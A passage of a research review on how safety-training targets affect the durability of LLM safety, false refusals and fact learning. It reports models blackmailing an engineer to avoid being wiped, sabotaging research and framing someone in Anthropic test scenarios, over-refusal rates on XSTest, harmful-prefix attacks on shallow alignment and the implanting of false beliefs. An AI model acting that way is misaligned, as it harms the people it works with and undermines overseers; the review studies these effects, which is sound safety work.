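Training on randomly reworded stock refusals did not make safety last as well as training on full responses did. The experiment doesn't compare uniform targets with varied ones, because the stock refusals already vary in wording. Without a condition that repeats a single refusal, it can't show whether the rewording helped at all.

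The results for the original responses are hard to explain with the uniformity hypothesis. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful BeaverTails instructions begin with the same four words. The Llama experiment took its harmful prompts from BeaverTails, so its original targets probably had very repetitive openings. Yet the model trained on them kept 50% of its safety, compared with 35% for the model trained on stock refusals, so some other property of the original responses must have helped.

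Length is one possible explanation. The tailored targets for Llama averaged 117 words, so a thousand of them contain over 100,000 words of safety text, whereas a thousand stock refusals contain perhaps 8,000. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the proportion of safety text matters. They kept 1,000 tailored safety examples but reduced the number of ordinary ones, raising the share of safety examples from 10% to as much as 80%. Safety then lasted better, although usefulness declined. Longer targets similarly raise the share of scored tokens that concern safety. The judge probably didn't favour length in itself, since it gave short refusals and padded ones the same top mark.

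Tailored targets also preserved more safety than stock refusals when Llama was later fine-tuned on 7,473 school mathematics problems. The model trained on stock refusals declined 60.6% of AdvBench requests before this fine-tuning and 16.2% afterwards, while the model trained on tailored targets declined 67.7% before and 34.2% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran this test only on Llama, the model on which tailored targets had done best.

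Tailored targets did not reduce false refusals. Right after safety training, Llama refused 23 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts when trained on stock refusals, 20 when trained on the original responses and 24 when trained on tailored ones. Under the information argument, tailored targets should have brought a clear improvement, and Kim and Kim found a large one when they replaced refusal statements with rationales. There was less room for improvement here, because the model trained on stock refusals already declined only 9.2% of the safe prompts. It had trained on a smaller share of safety examples than Kim and Kim's models, and the judge used here was more lenient towards answers that include a warning. Still, the result suggests that changing the targets can make safety more durable without making a model better at recognizing harmless requests.

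### Perplexity as a rival explanation

Safe behaviour may survive later fine-tuning because the targets were already likely under the original model, so training on them changed the model less, rather than because the targets are varied. Responses written by a language model tend to be both varied and likely, so the two causes are easy to confuse.

Zhang and colleagues used the original model to measure the perplexity of each fine-tuned model's responses to safety prompts. For Llama, the perplexity was 38.4 after training on stock refusals, 6.5 after the original responses and 3.6 after the tailored ones. Across targets, higher perplexity went with a larger rise in harmfulness during later training. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 when they pooled all the results. Perplexity therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to just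 under half of the variation within a setting, and about 8% overall. Zhang and colleagues treat perplexity as a rough predictor rather than a cause, and found little further benefit once it fell below about 3.

Failed safety training could produce part of this correlation. A model that still complies with harmful requests writes ordinary answers, which have low perplexity, and it has little safety left to lose. For example, one Llama variant had a perplexity of 3.6, and its harmful rate rose by only 4.6 points, but that rate was already 77.4% before the later training.

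Choosing the targets by perplexity gives a better test. Zhang and colleagues did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. They sampled 50 responses per prompt from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, set aside the unsafe ones, and used several methods to pick the chosen response.

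| Rule for picking the safe response | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8 | 58.6 | 43.8 |
| Safest and most helpful combined | 13.3 | 60.8 | 47.5 |
| Random | 11.9 | 61.0 | 49.0 |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9 | 65.8 | 52.9 |

Picking the most likely candidates instead of the least likely ones reduced the loss by 9 points, even though all the candidates came from one model and met the same safety standard. This supports the idea that perplexity itself has an effect. But the effect is modest compared with the total loss, and the table gives no error bars. Length may also be a factor again, because long responses often have lower perplexity per token.

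The main DPO experiment gives even less support to the claim that natural targets last longer. It compared a public dataset's pairs of safe and unsafe responses with new pairs that Zhang and colleagues picked from each model's own responses for safety and helpfulness. After later fine-tuning, the harmful rate on three models was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the new pairs than with the public ones. On two of those models, however, it had risen more with the new pairs, by 26.3 points against 20.5 on Alpaca and by 42.3 against 41.0 on Vicuna. The third model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave almost no harmful responses after DPO with either set of pairs, but responded harmfully to over 70% of requests after training on harmless instructions.

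The rewritten responses in the experiment by Huang and colleagues may separate the effect of perplexity from that of variety. Safety faded more slowly after training on the rewritten set, even though a poetic or witty refusal is presumably less likely under a base model than a plain one. If perplexity were the whole explanation, safety should have faded faster. Measuring the perplexity of the four sets would test this argument.

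### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety is easily lost because safety training mainly changes how a response begins. They asked the base version of Llama-2-7B to respond to the HEx-PHI instructions, and 68.6% of its responses were harmful. When they forced each response to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A base model can therefore already continue a refusal once it is given the opening, so safety training only needs to make that opening likely.

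The researchers then compared safety-trained chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The predicted probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. In line with this, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful continuation in 42% of cases. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this concentration of safety training's effect in the first few tokens to language models' tendency to stay consistent with the text so far.

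Fine-tuning on harmless data can disturb these openings quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten steps, then only to 25.5% after more than 600. The largest gradients in these early steps came from the first tokens of the responses. The researchers suggest this is because the chat model had learned to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the new data started directly with the answer. Because the model gave these stock phrases a high probability, correcting it required large changes, which may also have damaged refusals.

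If this is right, uniform openings in ordinary answers also make safety fragile. Experiments that vary only the safe responses can't detect this.

It also suggests a simple remedy, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the harmful rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of harmless training, with and without this warm-up. The last two columns are for a version also trained on "recovery examples", explained below.

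| Later training | Chat model | With warm-up | Chat model plus recovery examples | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Warm-up alone prevented most of the loss on the first two tasks, without any change to the safety data. Qi and colleagues also tried a penalty for changing the first five tokens. Without warm-up, the penalty hardly helped on summaries, leaving the harmful rate at 23.1%. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, it was about 89% without the penalty, whether or not warm-up was used. The penalty reduced it to 29.1% alone and to 4.6% with warm-up.

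How much safety a model loses therefore depends heavily on the settings of the later training. Huang and colleagues used no warm-up in their narrowness experiment, although their learning rate was only a twentieth of what Qi and colleagues used for Llama. Under a gentler schedule, the differences between targets might shrink along with the total loss of safety.

A recovery example consists of part of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, and the loss covers only the refusal. Qi and colleagues built these examples from 256 harmful instructions. Half the time the refusal came at the start as usual, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat itself generated the refusals, and it opened 96.1% of its responses to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The wording therefore stayed uniform while the position varied, so this tests structural diversity.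 Safety survived later fine-tuning much better, but the chat model used for comparison had no extra safety training. A fairer control would have trained on the same 256 instructions with every refusal at the start.

Zhang and colleagues tested two variants of deeper targets on base models. One placed a sentence of the model's natural output before the safe response, and the other followed the method of Qi and colleagues. Each variant was tested with three kinds of target on three models, for 18 cases in total. The harmful rate after later training was lower than with the ordinary form of the target in only four cases, and in two of those the difference was little more than a point. Neither variant helped on any model with tailored targets.

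Harmful responses increased less for the deeper versions in 12 of the 18 cases, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that depth improves retention. But many of the deeper versions started out much less safe. With stock refusals on Llama, 77.4% of the deeper version's responses were harmful at the start, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary version. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unsafe text placed before the safe response taught the models to produce unsafe text. Qi and colleagues avoided this by leaving that text out of the loss, and they started from a chat model that was already safe.

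Training in stages may also deepen safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that safety fades faster when the safety data is similar to the later fine-tuning data. They started with 7,774 harmful prompts with responses by Llama-2-7B-Chat and selected the examples most similar to the later data, the least similar ones, or a random set. They measured similarity using the model's internal state at the last token of the response. They then trained Llama-2 base models on general conversations plus one of these sets, and afterward on Alpaca or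 conversation summaries.

The table gives the percentage of harmful responses to HEx-PHI at the end.

| Model | Safety examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 5,000 | Summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3 | 56.3 | 45.3 |
| 7B | 1,000 | Summaries | 55.0 | 48.7 | 47.7 |
| 13B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 |
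| 13B | 5,000 | Summaries | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 |
| 13B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 56.0 | 59.3 | 50.3 |
| 13B | 1,000 | Summaries | 85.7 | 80.0 | 77.0 |

The least similar examples gave the safest model in every row, by 3 to 10 points over the most similar ones. If similarity were the main cause, the random sets should fall in between, but they did worst in three of the four Alpaca rows. The larger model also showed some of the gap before the later training. With 5,000 examples, it gave harmful responses to an average of 16.7% of prompts after training on the most similar examples and 10.3% after training on the least similar ones. This 6.4-point difference is larger than the one measured after the later training on Alpaca.

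The amount of safety data mattered more than how it was selected. When the 7B model trained on all 7,774 safety examples, its harmful rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 32.3%, lower than with any of the selected sets.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models trained on tailored targets ended up safer than those trained on stock refusals. Similarity between the targets and the later fine-tuning data is unlikely to explain this. Hsiung and colleagues argue that such similarity makes safety training less durable, and a paragraph that analyses a request presumably resembles an Alpaca answer more than a one-line apology does. By their argument, the tailored targets should have been less durable, so similarity may have hidden part of their advantage. It could also make the ranking of targets depend on the later task, which a test using only Alpaca would not show.

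## Memorization and paraphrase studies of learned facts

Several groups have used made-up or unfamiliar facts to study how training on the same content in one wording or in many affects a model. They used facts because a statement about where an invented person was born is either right or wrong, whereas judging a refusal often takes some discretion. Their results are therefore easier to interpret than those of the refusal experiments, but facts and refusals differ in ways that limit the comparison.

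### Measures of memorization

The strictest measure of memorization is verbatim recall. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) defines a passage as memorized if the model, given the $k$ tokens that precede it, reproduces it exactly using greedy decoding. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) points out that repeated sampling may recover memorized text that greedy decoding misses.

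Another approach compares a model's loss on text it has seen with its loss on new text of the same kind. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) used an artificial source of text with a known entropy, which sets the lowest loss any model can reach on new text from that source. The trained models' loss on their training text was far below this limit, so they must have memorized that text.

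These two measures would disagree about stock refusals. A model trained on one fixed refusal can reach 100% verbatim recall. But the same sentence is also the correct target for a new harmful prompt, so the loss is about as low on unseen examples as on seen ones, which suggests no memorization.

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar conflict between measures, using artificial languages of high and low entropy. A fixed recall threshold counted nearly all the low-entropy strings as memorized and none of the high-entropy ones. Measures that adjust for a string's predictability counted almost all the high-entropy strings as memorized but only some of the low-entropy ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes an "Entropy-Memorization Law", by which models memorize low-entropy text more easily. The choice of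 measure may explain part of that pattern.

There is much less doubt that repeated training text is linked to verbatim recall, which *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the most widely corroborated result in the field. In one example from *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025), a medical passage appeared 16 times in the fine-tuning data. When sampling had little randomness, the model completed all 26 remaining tokens of the passage correctly. With more randomness, it got the first six right and then continued in different words on the same subject.

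Small changes in wording do little to prevent memorization. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of a sequence in the training data and measured how reliably a test could detect that the model had seen it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exact copies scored 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only to 0.87, and replacing about a third to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Refusals such as "I can't help with that" and "I can't assist with that" may therefore act almost like copies of one another.

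### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) ran the best-known experiment on rewording in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half the people, and then asked them about the other half.

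| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

When trained on one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each fact in the biography with over 99% accuracy, but it could rarely answer a question about the same fact. Birth dates were the main exception: 33% of answers were correct, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A larger model trained on each biography 1,350 times did no better.

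To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. After training on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The uniform text had apparently led the model to learn a shortcut, predicting the employer from the details that came before it, such as the birth date and university, instead of from the name. This shortcut works on the training text but fails when a question gives only the name. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could identify all six facts almost perfectly before the first one appeared.

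Changing the order of each person's facts helped more than changing the wording, with 70% correct compared with 41%. Reordering helped only when the training data presented the same person's facts in several orders, and one random order per person did not help at all.

The same is true of wording. Each sentence came from one of about 50 templates, so different people's biographies were worded differently even in the first row of the table. This variety did not make the facts retrievable, but having several versions of each person's biography did. Most safety datasets resemble the first row because they pair each prompt with a single response. Drawing that response from a list of refusals varies the wording across prompts, but each prompt still has only one wording.

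Developers might not need to reword every target, because varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one biography. When Allen-Zhu and Li included the questions and answers in the original training, accuracy reached 86.6% with just one biography per person, so practice with the kind of question used in the test largely removed the need for varied text.

Later work supports the main finding but suggests that a few versions are enough. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the biography dataset, describes varied text as crucial for acquiring knowledge rather than just memorizing. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) fine-tuned an existing Llama model on facts about companies and found that accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases but began to level off at about three.

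### From describing a behaviour to performing it

A second experiment from 2023 is more relevant to safety training in one respect, because it tested a model's behaviour. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German". They then asked the model to respond as Pangolin, without mentioning German or giving any examples of Pangolin's replies.

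After training on 300 copies of each description, the model performed the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. After training on 300 paraphrases, it succeeded 17% of the time. When they kept the dataset the same size and paraphrased only a tenth of it, the model still did better than before training. Some paraphrases added details to the original sentence, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of wording.

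Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as the largest ones, but were much worse at acting on them. By analogy, a model may be able to state a rule about harmful requests without following it.

Paraphrasing also has a clear limit. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each that all kept the name and the description in the same order.

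| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When asked who directed a film, a model trained on text that put the director's name before the film assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Order also mattered in instructions. Llama models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" answered over 80% of new test questions correctly, compared with less than 7% when the training instructions put the answer before the question.

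*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the reversal curse arises because next-token prediction only trains a model to predict later text from earlier text. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a fact in one direction gives a model no preference for the right answer in the other.

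Researchers have since found workarounds, but all of them change what the model has to predict. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on reversed text as well as the original, keeping names intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested several training objectives and found that reversal works only if the model has to predict the name at some point in training. Even then, the model seems to store the two directions as separate facts.

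In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using multiple-choice scoring. The fine-tuned model scored near zero on reversed facts, well below chance, because it always picked names it had seen as training targets. A model may falsely refuse for a similar reason, falling back on a response it has often been trained to produce. When the whole dataset was in the prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning, Gemini answered almost every reversed question correctly. It did about as well when the researchers added reversals and other inferences to the fine-tuning data.

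### Rewording compared with new content

Many ways of varying text also add explanations, examples or connections, so comparing them with plain paraphrases helps separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books. Training on the original texts made the model worse at answering questions about them. Accuracy rose slowly with paraphrases, so the researchers stopped generating them at 38 million tokens. They had more success with EntiGraph, a method that lists the people, places and ideas in a text and prompts a language model to write about how they are related. Training on 455 million tokens of this material raised accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. EntiGraph was used to produce far more text, but accuracy also rose faster with it than with paraphrases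 over the range of token counts tested for both.

Yang and colleagues suggest that EntiGraph rearranges the knowledge in its source, for example by stating a link between A and C that the source only implies through B. It is not supposed to add facts from outside the source. Their model of this process assumes that training stores only the relations that the text states.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) asks a language model to devise its own ways of studying a document and then apply them. The resulting text was more diverse (lower self-BLEU) than paraphrases or question-answer pairs, and models trained on it learned the facts better, although the question-answer pairs covered more of the answers needed for the test.

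More recently, *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of variety has limits too. It compared paraphrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading and question-answer pairs with up to 700 million tokens, and all four levelled off below the accuracy of a model that could look up the source text. Mixing paraphrases, EntiGraph documents and Active Reading documents barely helped. Paraphrasing and Active Reading varied the style but repeated the same topics, while EntiGraph varied only the topics. Adding an instruction to focus on a particular question made the Active Reading documents more varied in wording and meaning, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers added more of them to a mixture with question-answer pairs.

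Han and colleagues also found that question-answer pairs worked poorly when the answers contained no explanation. This resembles the weak results of bare refusals, and length may be a confounder in both cases.

In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 models on the content of 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports, giving every model the same number of tokens about them. Some models saw only the original documents, and others saw paraphrases or "auxiliary views", which present the same knowledge as blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer pages. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model in conditions close to ordinary pretraining. The last column shows the log-probability of the exact words missing from a sentence, where values closer to zero are better.

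| Training text | Facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice | Exact wording of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.343 | 0.413 | −16.30 |
| Original only | 0.372 | 0.421 | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 0.375 | 0.417 | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 0.403 | 0.492 | −9.56 |
| Auxiliary views only | 0.423 | 0.509 | −11.99 |

Paraphrases did no better than repeating the original. Auxiliary views improved both multiple-choice scores, even though they contained the tested words less often than the paraphrases did. Without the original documents, the model was worse at completing the exact wording but better at choosing the right answer, so verbatim recall can worsen while usable knowledge improves. Different models wrote the paraphrases and the auxiliary views, but Lee and colleagues report that the benefit doesn't depend on a strong writer model.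 The benefit grew with the size of the trained model, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained little.

In other runs, paraphrasing did help, but only with smaller batches (fewer examples per training step). Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. Paraphrasing could therefore also be more useful in safety fine-tuning, which often uses small batches.

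Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. The paraphrases worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model directly about the fact, but much less well when the fact mattered only indirectly, as when the model had to write code for a smart oven. A test of refusals that resembles the training prompts could also miss the benefits of varied targets.

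### How far the results apply to refusals

The biography experiments support part of the hypothesis about uniform targets. They show that repetitive text can lead a model to rely on the wrong feature, and that a low training loss doesn't reveal the problem. But the experiments also seem to contradict the prediction that surface diversity has no effect on generalization. Using five wordings of a biography raised accuracy from 9.7% to 41%, even though the rewordings add no information about the person, only the kind of variety that $H(Y\mid X)$ measures.

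However, the shortcut in the biographies was inside the text that the model learned to produce, where one detail predicted the next. Rewording and shuffling broke that link. In safety data, the suspected shortcut links the prompt to the response, and "blow up" in a prompt predicts a refusal equally well however the refusal is worded. There is therefore less reason to expect paraphrasing the targets to help, which fits the uneven results of Kim and Kim's fifteen refusal statements.

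The experiments on facts also test whether a model fails to use what it learned in a new setting, whereas a model that refuses falsely is applying what it learned too widely. Training that makes a model apply a fact more widely therefore counts as a success, but the same effect on refusals could make false refusals worse. Slocum and colleagues found that even models trained on varied documents brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. They reduced this by adding an equal amount of ordinary web text and starting each synthetic document with a tag.

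Invented facts are also new to the model, whereas Qi and colleagues found that even a base model can already continue a refusal. Safety training mostly has to teach when to refuse, and the fact experiments provide little evidence about that. The reversal curse is not a direct obstacle either, because the request comes before the refusal in both training and use.

Training format also matters. Most of these studies train on whole documents, while safety fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on responses. Slocum and colleagues found that conversations implanted false facts less strongly than documents when they trained only on the assistant's replies, but equally well when they also trained on the user's messages. Training on documents about a constitution, which state how a model should behave, is therefore closer to these experiments than training on refusals is.

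A small experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to teaching a policy. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions and tested whether a model could apply them to new combinations. With eight training examples, the model did better when a short note before each answer identified the types of expression involved. Neither the same note placed after the answer nor random statements about mathematics produced this improvement. This agrees with the finding that a reason helps most when it is specific to the request and comes before the refusal. But the model also wrote such a note before answering each test question. Writing it may have helped the model work out the answer, so the benefit may not come from what it learned in training.

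## Rewriting responses to include reasons

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) separated what a model gains by learning to write explanations from what it gains by writing them during a test. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, they trained agents to explain their task without letting the explanations influence what the agents did next.

### Explanations as training targets

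The agents moved around simulated rooms with four objects and learned by trial and error to choose the odd one out. Some also learned to predict a short explanation, such as a sentence about what made an object unique. The explanation came from a separate output that did not affect their movements.

In one version of the task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture during training, so all three features predicted the reward perfectly. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents trained on explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, though each condition had only three training runs.

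The rewards were identical in every condition, so the explanations determined which of several equally successful rules the agents learned. They can only have helped indirectly, by training internal features that the agents also used to choose. A specific reason after a fixed apology would have to help in the same way.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that explanations related to what the agent had just done worked better than training signals unrelated to its behaviour. One of those signals required the agent to reconstruct the images it saw, which supplies far more information than a sentence does. A target's subject can therefore matter more than how much information it contains.

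Explanations can also teach a model to rely on the wrong feature. The agents learned whichever feature the explanations named, so a safety dataset whose reasons repeatedly cite a dangerous word might strengthen the model's reliance on that word. The agents were also small networks with no prior knowledge of colour or shape, whereas a language model knows a good deal about harm before safety training begins.

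### Correct behaviour, with more or less ethical reasoning

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested explanations on a much larger scale. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, Claude is about to be wiped and finds emails showing that the engineer responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

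The researchers blame the model's misbehavior on a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and rarely showed the model using tools such as email. They suggest that in unfamiliar settings the model falls back on what it learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In line with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in the research-sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

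They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests. They collected responses to these scenarios, used a language model to discard any in which the assistant misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest (30 million tokens). Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right decision in a situation much like the tests.

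Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they produced the responses:

1. They added an instruction to the system prompt of each scenario. The most effective one described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI, opposes deception, openly objects to unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans.
2. The model responded with this instruction in view.
3. The researchers again discarded responses that showed misconduct.
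4. They deleted the instruction and trained the model on the original scenario paired with the new response.

If the instruction had stayed in the training data, the model could have learned to reason this way only when told to. Without it, the model has to learn to do so from the scenario alone. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% when the researchers increased the training data to 85 million tokens. They repeated some comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

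Neither set of responses was uniform, so the improvement from 15% to 3% isn't evidence against uniform targets. In a published example without the added instruction, the model discusses a damaged ship's propeller, a rival AI and the case for sabotage, then declines to take part on the grounds that sabotage would compromise its integrity. More of the example with the instruction is about ethical obligations. That example also repeats parts of the instruction, including its opposition to deception. The same instruction shaped every response in that dataset, so the better responses could have been more alike than the others.

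Kutasov and colleagues did not measure lexical diversity in any of these datasets. Their experiments varied the quality of the responses and the reasoning in them, and probably their length too. Extended thinking was turned off, so "reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible response.

During training, the researchers also paired well-behaved responses with prompts that included an instruction to stop at nothing. They report that this reduced misconduct further, presumably because the model had to learn to behave well despite the instruction.

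### The difficult-advice dataset

Training on scenarios that resemble a test can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user, not the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect 20% or 25% of the network without human approval, up from 10%. Claude declines to name a figure because the decision belongs to people who know the grid. It then asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests a tiered system. The response would make no sense as a reply to a different prompt, so it easily passes the test for prompt-grounded diversity.

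The pipeline has six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt.
5. Generate a response under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

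With only 3 million tokens, this dataset improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The trained model also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues then removed individual steps to find out which ones mattered.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
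|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct behaviour | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| Difficult advice, full pipeline | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without prompt rewriting (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without response rewriting (step 6) | 19% |

The full-pipeline figure follows from the researchers' statement that step 6 alone reduced misconduct 19-fold, although their introduction says the dataset reduced it to zero. Leaving out the response rewriting removed nearly all the benefit, while leaving out the prompt rewriting made no difference beyond the margin of error.

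This is the most direct comparison of prompts and responses in a production model, and it strongly favours working on the responses. However, it compares two editing steps rather than two kinds of diversity. The dataset without step 4 still had prompts from many sections of the constitution and many invented situations. It lacked polish and some variety of style, since too many system prompts began with "You are", according to the guidance for rewriting prompts. Misconduct was also already near 1%, so better prompts could reduce it only slightly.

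The choice of situations clearly mattered. Training on advice, using about 1/28 as many tokens, matched the result of training on test-like scenarios, and the two datasets differed largely in their prompts.

The 19% is also puzzling because the responses without step 6 still came from a model with a temporary instruction to follow the constitution, and a similar technique had reduced misconduct to 3% on the test-like scenarios. The advice dataset was much smaller and less like the tests, which may be why good but unedited responses weren't enough. Kutasov and colleagues don't explain the gap or report how much longer the rewriting made the responses.

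### Targets in the model's own style

Training a model on its own responses is a form of self-distillation. The model usually generates these responses under better conditions than it will have later, for example with extra instructions or a chance to revise. Both Anthropic pipelines work this way. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice dataset it was then trained on. The researchers preferred Sonnet 4 to the larger Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they wanted to remove.

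Self-distillation should keep perplexity low, and low-perplexity targets seem to do less damage to a model's other abilities and to make safety last somewhat longer. However, low perplexity cannot explain the benefit of step 6. Sonnet 4 wrote both the drafts and the revisions, but the revisions probably had higher perplexity under the original model, because it wrote them with a section of the constitution in view and instructions to change the draft. If low perplexity were all that mattered, the drafts should have worked at least as well.

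The measurements were taken immediately after fine-tuning, so they don't rule out a benefit for retention. They also don't show that a model is the best writer of its own targets. Si and colleagues, for example, got better results from GPT-4's reflections than from the base models' own. A model that writes its own targets can only distil judgment it can already show under some conditions.

### Plain and reasoned responses in smaller models

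The Anthropic experiments measured misconduct, not false refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured false refusals and harmful responses in three open base models. They trained each model on 16,000 ordinary prompts from Alpaca and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, with either plain responses or responses preceded by reasoning written by GPT-4o. The table shows percentages, and lower is better. StrongREJECT contains direct harmful requests and several kinds of disguised ones, while the WildJailbreak prompts are all disguised.

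| Model | Responses in training | False refusals, XSTest | Harmful, StrongREJECT | Harmful, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | 59.6 | 34.3 | 47.8 |
| | With reasoning | 42.8 | 6.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 36.0 | 31.0 | 44.2 |
| | With reasoning | 0.8 | 7.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Plain | 62.4 | 7.4 | 35.3 |
| | With reasoning | 24.0 | 4.3 | 36.6 |

Reasoning reduced false refusals in all three models without making them more likely to help with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, so a general shift towards compliance can't explain the improvement. The benefit on WildJailbreak was small for Llama and Gemma and absent for Qwen.

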